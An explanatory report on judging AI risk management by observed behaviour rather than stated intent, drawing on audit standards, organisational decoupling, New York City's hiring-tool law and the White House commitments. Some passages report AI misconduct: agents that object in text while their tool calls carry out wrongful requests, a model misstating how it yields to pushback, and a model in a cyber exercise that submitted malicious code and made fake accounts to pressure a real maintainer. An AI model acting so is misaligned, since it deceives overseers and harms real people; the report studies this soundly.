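# Measuring observed behaviour rather than stated intent in AI risk management: methods and limitations

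## What is the difference between stated intent and observed behaviour?

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could cause, limiting it, and checking that the limits hold. Banks, hospitals, government departments and AI developers all do some version of this. Regulators, customers and boards want to know whether they do it well, and can look at two kinds of evidence. Stated intent is what a party says about its own conduct or commits to, as in a policy, signed declaration or questionnaire answer. Observed behaviour is what the party did, as far as someone recorded it in a log, test transcript or incident file.

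Economists have long distinguished stated preferences (what people say they would choose) from revealed preferences (what they choose when they have to give something up). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), early studies asked models survey-style questions, while recent ones record what models choose in detailed scenarios. Stated intent and behaviour can differ without any dishonesty. For example, a manager can write a policy in good faith and then give staff too little time to follow it.

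The organisation, its staff and the AI system each produce evidence of both stated intent and observed behaviour. An organisation may have a policy that no AI system goes live before a safety review. The matching behaviour is whether each system's review took place before its launch, which can be checked from the two dates. An employee may answer in a survey, "I always check AI-drafted letters before I send them." The matching behaviour is what the employee does between opening a draft and sending it, which the letter-writing software may log.

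An AI system's stated intent is its own account of what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. It answered 0% for every exam subject. When they tested this by asking it exam questions and disputing its correct answers, it abandoned some of them, more often in some subjects than in others.

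An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, can produce a statement and an action that contradicts it in the same session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary workplace tools and asked for plainly wrongful things, such as a hiring filter that shows only men. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the model's text contained a refusal or objection, but the call carried out the harmful request. Anyone grading only the text would have counted those cases as safe.

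### A bank's approval rule

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle 200,000 changes a month to customers' payout details, which identify the accounts where the bank sends their money. A wrong change can send someone's pension to a thief, so the bank's policy requires a person to approve each change before it takes effect.

Once a year, the head of operations signs an attestation that a member of staff approves every change to payout details. An attestation is a formal statement, by an organisation or an auditor, that people follow a rule or that a safeguard exists. The board learns from it that a named person accepts responsibility for the rule, but that person can sign it without counting how many changes staff approved.

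The bank also reports a compliance metric, which is a measure of how many required steps were completed. Examples are the share of staff trained and the share of AI systems registered. The bank's metric is the share of last month's changes with a completed approval field. It is 100% because the software holds each change until somebody fills in the field.

A behavioural measure is a number computed from records of what people, organisations or AI systems did. Suppose an analyst joins the approval log to the log of screens that each approver opened, and finds that in 62,000 of the 200,000 cases (31%) the approver never opened the customer's request. The attestation and the metric are still literally correct, because a member of staff did approve every change, but the purpose of the rule was to have somebody look at each request.

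### From attestation to measured harm

Several other kinds of evidence fall between the signed statement and the lost pension. The table lists them roughly in order of how strongly they are linked to conduct, starting with the weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement | The head of operations declares that staff approve every change |
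| Document | A policy, procedure or risk register | A written approval procedure |
| Compliance metric | A count of completed steps | Approval field complete for 100% of changes |
| Staged test | Conduct in a situation that testers set up | Testers plant fraudulent requests and count the approvals |
| Record of normal operation | Logs of ordinary work | 31% of approvals given with the request unopened |
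| Measured harm | Losses or injuries | Payouts sent to the wrong account |

Financial auditors have used a similar ordering for years. *AS 2201*, the internal controls standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, requires auditors to test both whether a control would work if competent people operated it as prescribed (design effectiveness) and whether they do operate it that way (operating effectiveness). The standard ranks tests from least to most evidence: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The bank's attestation therefore falls short of the standard if it rests only on what managers told the head of operations.

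"Observation" ranks low on the auditors' list because there it means only watching someone do the job. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, gives two reasons for caution. The auditor sees only that moment, and people may act differently when they are observed or expect to be, which is known as the observer effect. A log of a whole month's approvals covers more than one moment, but staff who know about the log may still change their behaviour.

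Documents and metrics can be weaker evidence of behaviour than they seem. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) warns that a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective, so the auditor has to look at the steps the reviewer took. The bank's approval field is such a sign-off. Scores in a risk register can also be mistaken for observations. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has project teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two, so an unlikely catastrophe (2 times 5) scores 10. The guidance encourages teams to base the likelihood on historical data and monitoring, but where they have none, the score rests on their judgement.

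Certificates are also limited in scope. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ISO 27001, a widely used information-security standard, governs how a company manages its processes, whereas a deployed model's behaviour can vary with prompts that nobody tried at certification.

A staged test lets an assessor observe behaviour directly, under conditions the assessor chooses. *Risk Intelligence*, a working draft on AI governance, gives the example of a company that says it monitors AI risk in real time. An assessor can ask for the past 90 days of alerts and responses, or can inject a simulated fault, such as a sudden shift in the data entering a model, and time how long staff take to detect and escalate it. The simulated fault tests a response that ordinary operation might not require for years, but it does not show how staff respond when nobody has arranged a test.

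Measured harm comes last in the table because the rule exists to prevent it, but it is an unreliable guide to conduct. The bank could approve thousands of requests without reviewing them and lose nothing if no thief happened to submit one that month. The ordering is rough in other ways too, since a careful auditor's attestation based on re-performance can be better evidence than a log with half its entries missing.

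### Validity and exposure

Two questions apply to any of these measures: does it capture the right thing, and out of how many occasions?

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal work on validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure attributes, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. "Careful checking" is another such attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used rather than of the test itself. The bank's 100% is a sound measure of whether the software blocks changes that lack an approval, but a poor measure of whether staff check changes.

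Messick named two main threats to a measure's validity, and the approval field has both. A measure can leave out part of what it is supposed to capture, and the field doesn't record whether the approver looked at the request. A score can also depend on something else, in this case software that doesn't allow the field to be left empty. The analyst's 31% is a better measure but still a vulnerable one, because people can open a request without reading it. If the bank began to pay bonuses for opened requests, approvers could open and close each one in a second. That would be a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less informative once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it.

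Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than one might expect. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cautions that several indicators may agree because they share the same bias. If the attestation, the metric and the board's dashboard all draw on the approval field, the board has only one piece of evidence.

Exposure is the number of times a behaviour could have occurred, and it is the denominator of the behaviour's rate. The bank's 62,000 unopened requests would be 31% of 200,000 but only about 3% of two million. Exposure can be informative even before anyone reads a log. If twelve people approve all 200,000 changes in a month and each works 140 hours, they have about 30 seconds per change.

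Without a denominator, a count of harms is hard to interpret. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three quantities that public incident counts mix together. In simplified form:

expected reports = harmful events per occasion × number of occasions × share of events that someone reports

Any of the three can cause a rise in reports. The researchers could separate them fairly well for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test such cars to report collisions and keeps records of the miles driven. No such figure exists for deepfakes, so they built a substitute from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the leading deepfake software projects, which is a very indirect measure of how many deepfakes were made.

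The choice of unit matters as much as the denominator. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models in a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs. Almost all of the actions came from one model, Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, reports such actions in nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. Both percentages are correct, but someone deciding whether to deploy Mythos 5 needs the figure for that model.

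### What a record leaves open

"Observed" does not mean "true". Somebody decided which events to record and somebody decided what to call them.

Selection begins with the sampling frame, the set of events from which an observer can draw a sample. No sample can reveal events outside it. At the bank, the frame is the approval log, which omits any change an engineer makes directly in the database. This is why *AS 1105* requires auditors who rely on a company's own records to test whether those records are accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep them so. One way to test the records is a back-check, in which an independent party repeats a measurement to see whether the first report was true.

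Public records of AI failures have much larger gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares companies' risk disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. It relies on incident databases that draw on media coverage, so it misses unreported events and over-represents large, English-speaking companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents and found actual harm in 38% of them. That percentage depends largely on where the records came from, and it would fall if security researchers contributed more of them, even if agents were no safer. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures, but in only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures of vulnerabilities.

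The results also depend on how researchers classify behaviour. Kumar and colleagues judged that the agent itself had acted in 380 records, and 33% of these involved harm. Depending on how they classified the contested records, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. In the study by Bonás and colleagues, models made at least one tool call in 17,791 cases, but some calls only looked up information and others alerted the compliance department to the wrongful request. The researchers used another AI model as a judge to separate harmful calls from defensive ones. On 83 cases that one of the researchers also labelled, the researcher and the judge agreed 89% of the time on whether the conduct was harmful, but the researcher confirmed only two-thirds of the cases that the judge had labelled "refused but did it anyway". The 8.57% figure is therefore less certain than the overall rate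 of harmful calls, although the gap between stated intent and behaviour appeared whichever company's model was the judge.

Even an accurate, well-classified record does not by itself reveal intent. An approver who never opens a request may be careless, may have only 30 seconds per case, or may see everything relevant in a preview pane. All three cases produce the same log entry, but each needs a different remedy.

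The temptation to read a motive into the record is stronger with AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported impressive signing by chimpanzees until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed videos of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim did make the signs, but the researchers were wrong to interpret them as language. Similarly, under a scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study can earn the top mark for validity only if it addresses more mundane explanations of a model's behaviour, such as memorisation or simply following instructions.

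The AISI incident shows how hard the question can be even with a full transcript. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). According to AISI's technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. Such reasoning resembles evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that someone is probably testing it, except that the people in the original incident were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly,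 it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to have settled what the model believed, but they recommend that evaluators treat the attacks as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

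## Why do organisations rely on attestations and compliance metrics?

Making a statement nearly always takes less work than observing behaviour. The head of operations at the hypothetical bank can sign the yearly attestation in a minute, but to check it, the analyst needed two sets of logs and permission to examine colleagues' work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier to evaluating AI, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research added that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. Lawmakers face the same temptation. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools leaves out disability, reportedly because it would be too hard to measure.

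Organisations also rely on statements because they are available before a system is in use. If the bank chooses an AI agent in March and switches it on in April, nobody has a record in March of how that agent behaves at the bank. The vendor can supply test results and perhaps figures from other customers, but it can only make promises about how the agent will do the bank's own work.

Statements are also easier to compare than logs of behaviour. Ten vendors can fill in the same questionnaire or hold the same certificate, but their logs will differ in format, in what each vendor counts as an error, and in how difficult the logged work was. A vendor with a 2% error rate on difficult cases may have a better product than one with a 1% error rate on easy cases, and a purchasing department has no quick way to tell.

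### Too many firms to inspect

An attestation lets many customers rely on the same inspection. If 500 banks bought software from the same 40 vendors and each bank inspected every vendor, they would carry out 20,000 inspections. Only 40 would be needed if one auditor examined each vendor and all the banks accepted the report.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes how corporate buyers demand the report, sales teams hurry to get one, and everyone then moves on. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors and so has an interest in the reports' shortcomings, but the incentive is easy to see. Vendors need the report to make the sale and gain little from having better controls than it requires.

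Regulators have the same problem, and they know less about the technology than the companies they oversee. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI rules mostly direct companies to assess their own risks and choose their own remedies, rather than prescribing particular conduct or measurable results. Even the EU's AI Act leaves most providers of high-risk systems to evaluate themselves. Some scholars defend this approach as the only realistic one because companies have so much more expertise and money than regulators. The essay accepts that the companies' expertise is necessary but argues that it is insufficient, because companies lack independence and their routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants.

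A regulator that leaves risk management to companies still has to check something, and the natural choice is whether each company has a system for managing risk. In the 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described how auditors increasingly examined organisations' own systems of control as organisations became too large and complex for outsiders to examine their work directly. At the bank, such an auditor would confirm that the software holds each change until someone approves it, and might never look at a customer's request. Writing in The Independent when the pamphlet came out, Power argued that without strict external oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. But Power objected that Britain had extended a narrow conception of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including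 local and face-to-face ones.

### Credit from prosecutors and judges

A compliance programme can also help a company that gets into legal trouble. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The answers affect penalties and settlements. They also help prosecutors decide whether to charge the company at all, as the National Law Review's *Newly Updated Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs (ECCP) Addresses AI* explains, and since September 2024 the guidance has covered AI risks. Haynes Boone's *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management*, a law firm's advice to clients, notes that the guidance remains in effect even though the current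 administration pays less attention to corporate misconduct.

Officially, US prosecutors do not reward a company merely for having a compliance programme. But a company's existing documents can largely show that the programme is well designed, whereas showing that it works requires evidence of conduct.

Courts have sometimes accepted the existence of compliance structures as evidence of compliance. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, although no employment discrimination statute explicitly required any particular structure. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance inside organisations, and that lawyers and judges then adopted the same view. They call this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a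 law regulates shape what counts as obeying it. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges increasingly inferred an absence of discrimination from the mere presence of such structures. Judges did so most often when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intent.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. On average, judges deferred to about as many structures per case (0.40) as they scrutinised (0.42). Employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred, after controlling for the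 judge's politics, the type of claim and the plaintiff's characteristics.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how far courts could defer to an employer's policy. The employer's harassment policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and gave no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the defect in the reporting procedure but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

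The statistical result needs some caution because judges write opinions to justify a decision, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite the policy afterwards. Political sympathy for employers probably does not fully explain the association, since it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more. The findings also concern employment law in the last century, and courts may treat AI policies differently. Still, harm caused by AI often raises the kind of question on which these judges deferred most, such as whether a company took proper care.

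The EU's AI Act grants similar credit by design. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the first such standard was still a draft, so no provider could yet claim the presumption.

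### The risk of finding out

Before the analyst's count, the bank's board could honestly say it believed staff were looking at the requests. The count produced a file showing that in many cases they were not. If the bank cannot afford more approvers and does nothing, and a thief then diverts a customer's pension, the customer's lawyers may obtain the file and use it to argue that the bank knew. A manager who expects bad news and has no budget to act on it therefore has a reason not to order the count. Not ordering it also carries legal risk, because a court can hold a company responsible for failing to look, but it is harder to prove that someone should have known about a problem than to show from a file that they did.

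There is little direct evidence that AI companies avoid measurement for this reason. The closest evidence from the National Academies workshop is a remark by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said that stakeholders and regulators may understand concepts such as fairness differently, and that the potential legal implications can thwart some assessment work.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give a more general explanation of why organisations avoid looking closely at their own work, one that doesn't depend on fear of lawsuits. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from its daily activities, and argue that organisations often adopt a structure because society regards it as proper. In their account, having the structure brings legitimacy and resources and helps to ward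 off claims of negligence, whether or not it makes the work more effective.

General rules may not fit particular cases. A mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a class, and an approval procedure may not suit an office with 30 seconds for each case. Close inspection would only record the mismatch, so the organisation lets its formal structure and day-to-day work drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and leave goals vague, while data on results disappear from view. Hospitals, in their example, count patients treated rather than cured. Inspection becomes ceremonial, partly because a real inspection would imply that colleagues may be incompetent or dishonest.

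Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. A customer can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. AI safety seems similarly hard to judge, since a buyer cannot tell by inspecting a system how it will respond to an unusual request. Their article is theoretical and does not test these claims on data. They also do not accuse anyone of fraud. Staff in a decoupled organisation may work hard and informally to make things function, and the appearance of confidence can help them.

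Later researchers found this gap between policy and practice in real companies. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large US corporations that announced share buybacks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing companies to show that they had their managers under control. Some bought back the shares, while others did not carry out their plans. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unintended.

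A company can also follow its policy faithfully and achieve nothing. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling and argue that it has become more common than the gap between policy and practice, as organisations come under outside pressure to do what they say. At the bank, approvers might read all 200,000 requests and still miss forgeries that are too good to detect by reading. The attestation would be true and the analyst's log would show perfect behaviour, yet customers would lose as much money as before. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to build increasingly complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Moving from statements to behavioural measures does not solve this problem unless someone also checks that the behaviour reduces harm.

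### What the main certificates and frameworks examine

Companies often cite three documents when they describe how they manage AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. SOC 2 covers service companies in general. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Document | Who examines the organisation | What they examine | Records of operation |
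|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certification body | The management system: policy, objectives, risk assessment, internal audit, corrective action | Results of the monitoring that the organisation has chosen to do; event logs, unless it justifies leaving that control out |
| SOC 2 report | An independent auditor | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Type II: tests of whether controls operated over a period. Type I: design at one date only |
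| NIST framework | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | Voluntary guidance under the headings govern, map, measure and manage | Calls for monitoring of systems in use, with no pass mark |

All three therefore give operational records some role, but they leave the organisation considerable freedom to decide which records matter. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank could decide to monitor the share of changes with a completed approval field. An auditor would find that the monitoring was in order and that 100% of changes had the field completed. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call the certificate the strongest signal of due diligence available today, but say that it covers how an organisation governs itself and does not provide the technical evidence about a particular system that the AI Act requires.

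A SOC 2 Type II report comes closest to measuring observed behaviour. Chio describes it as confirmation that specific controls within an agreed scope operated effectively during a defined period. The result depends on how the company words the control. If the bank's control is "a member of staff approves each change", an auditor who samples the log will find an approval every time. If the control also requires the member of staff to read the customer's request first, an auditor who asks for evidence of reading will find none for almost a third of the sample. The bank words its own controls and has little reason to choose the version that is harder to meet. The report also depends on the auditor carrying out the tests. Former customers of the compliance company Delve allege that this did not happen, which Delve denies.

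The NIST framework has no official certificate, so a company that says it is "aligned" with the framework is describing itself. It could say this after monitoring its systems for years, or after spending an afternoon matching its existing policies to the framework's headings.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that most teams treat compliance as a documentation exercise, separate from the code that trains the model, and that the teams' evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it. They give no count to support this, and the lead author works for a company that builds an alternative. Their software runs checks during training and saves the results in a standard format. In a trial on a credit-scoring model, it tested five requirements and flagged one failure, a disparity between age groups. These results are better evidence than a signed form, but they describe the model before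 release and don't cover its later use.

### What a written commitment can do

When a company makes a specific public claim, regulators can hold it to that claim. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false and misleading statements about their use of AI. They paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Later that year DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer.

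Such cases need both kinds of evidence, since a regulator can show that a claim is false or unsupported only by finding out what the company did. They offer only a limited defence of attestation, because the penalties were small and the companies had exaggerated what their products could do rather than misdescribed a safeguard. Enforcement may also lead companies to replace claims that can be proved false, such as "A person reads every request before approval", with vague ones that are hard to disprove, such as "we take human oversight seriously".

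A written rule can also be used as evidence against the organisation that wrote it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), which Krieger and colleagues give as an example of proper scrutiny, an employer said it had refused to promote a woman because its policy forbade nepotism and her husband worked there. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken the rule's exact terms. Without a written policy, the court would have had much less to compare the company's conduct with.

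Studies of older management standards offer some evidence on whether adopting a formal system improves conduct. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied the quality management standard ISO 9001, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined the environmental standard ISO 14001 at more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's record of pollution and compliance.

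Neither study assigned certificates at random, so well-run companies may have been more likely to seek them, and matching and statistical controls may not fully correct for this. The results also may not apply to AI, because large US facilities already had to report their emissions, which gave managers and regulators a number to watch. Companies that use AI seldom have an equivalent.

Research on employment suggests that this kind of accountability matters. Krieger and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly on which corporate measures brought more women and members of minorities into management. Agreements were effective when they set tangible goals and the government would hold the company to them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have harmed the people they were meant to help.

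## Do organisations do what they say about AI?

To check an organisation's statement about AI against its conduct, an outsider needs to know what the organisation did and whether the statement applied at the time. Researchers studying a New York City law on hiring software could seldom find out either, although the law was meant to make such software visible.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates to substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement. It took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and gender bias and post the report on its website. The employer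 must also tell job seekers that a tool will analyse their applications. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

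In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave its score, which outsiders cannot see.

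### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and also checked the employer's profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers who organised the search then removed documents the students had misidentified, and worked with Consumer Reports to ask the employers by email about any documents the search had missed.

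Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published report were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use a covered tool. It may also use one and have decided that the law does not apply, be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and not published the result. Some of these employers are breaking the law and some are not, but their websites look the same. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether missing evidence of compliance is a violation because the outsider does not know whether the rule applies.

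The study does not establish how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the rate of compliance with the duty to publish is unknown. It could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used one, to 100%, if only the 18 that published did.

The employers' replies did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, a claim that nobody checked. Two supplied audit reports that the team had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. If that is true, the law changed this employer's behaviour, but a search of its website would give the same result as for an employer that ignored the law.

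A posted report is not perfect evidence either. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. In several documents that students took for notices, the companies actually stated that they did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. Relying on other factors as well does not by itself exempt a company from the law.

The search had limits. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and practice may differ in shops or warehouses. Some documents were also hard to find. Students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for a report, which for a job seeker is much the same as the document not existing.

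### Nine ratios out of 386

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Taken at face value, this would mean that hiring software in New York rarely produced disparities large enough to draw legal attention.

The researchers think it possible but unlikely that almost no employer in their sample had a tool that fell below the threshold. They suggest that employers may instead publish audits mainly when the results are favourable, or that some of the measurements may be wrong, though they have no direct evidence of mismeasurement. Studies of pollution control, including an experiment in Gujarat, India, have found false data from auditors as well as from the firms they inspect.

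There is more evidence of selective publication. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. The researchers also know of one employer that took its report down before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers' enquiry, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

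The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. At $1,500 a day, a year of non-compliance costs at most $547,500, and only if the law is enforced. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that not posting the audit is the smaller risk.

The 386 ratios also contain less information than readers might expect from their number. Employers may pool their data with that of other employers that use the same vendor's model. A pooled ratio describes how a tool performed across many companies and can hide a disparity at one of them. Some employers also posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 reports included only 13 different ones. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable, but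 employers left out 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

### The state's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

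The audit serves as a back-check on the regulator. The city's figure alone would have suggested that employers were complying almost perfectly, but it mostly reflected how the city had looked for violations. The auditors' figure of 17 cannot serve as a violation rate, because it counts potential violations and one company may account for several of them.

Some of the department's problems were procedural. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. Better procedures would not remove the other problem, which the students also faced. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty identifying non-compliance when employers did not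 disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

Reliance on complaints makes this worse. *Null Compliance* points out that applicants are unlikely to know whether a covered tool was involved, and people who never learn of a tool won't complain about it. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. We would expect few complaints whether employers obeyed the law or ignored it and told nobody. The city has agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations.

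New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a separate state audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In response to the audit, a city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That number would rise if agencies reported more fully, but also if they bought more tools. It doesn't show how complete the reporting is, because the total number of tools in use is unknown.

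### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to let people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

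Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators taken from the text of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They needed indicators with definite answers because some of the commitments are vague. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which a company could claim to have done after almost any improvement. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if they did not. The cut-off was the end of 2024.

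The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Scores were weakest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The security score is made up of three indicators: cybersecurity practices, insider threat programmes, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

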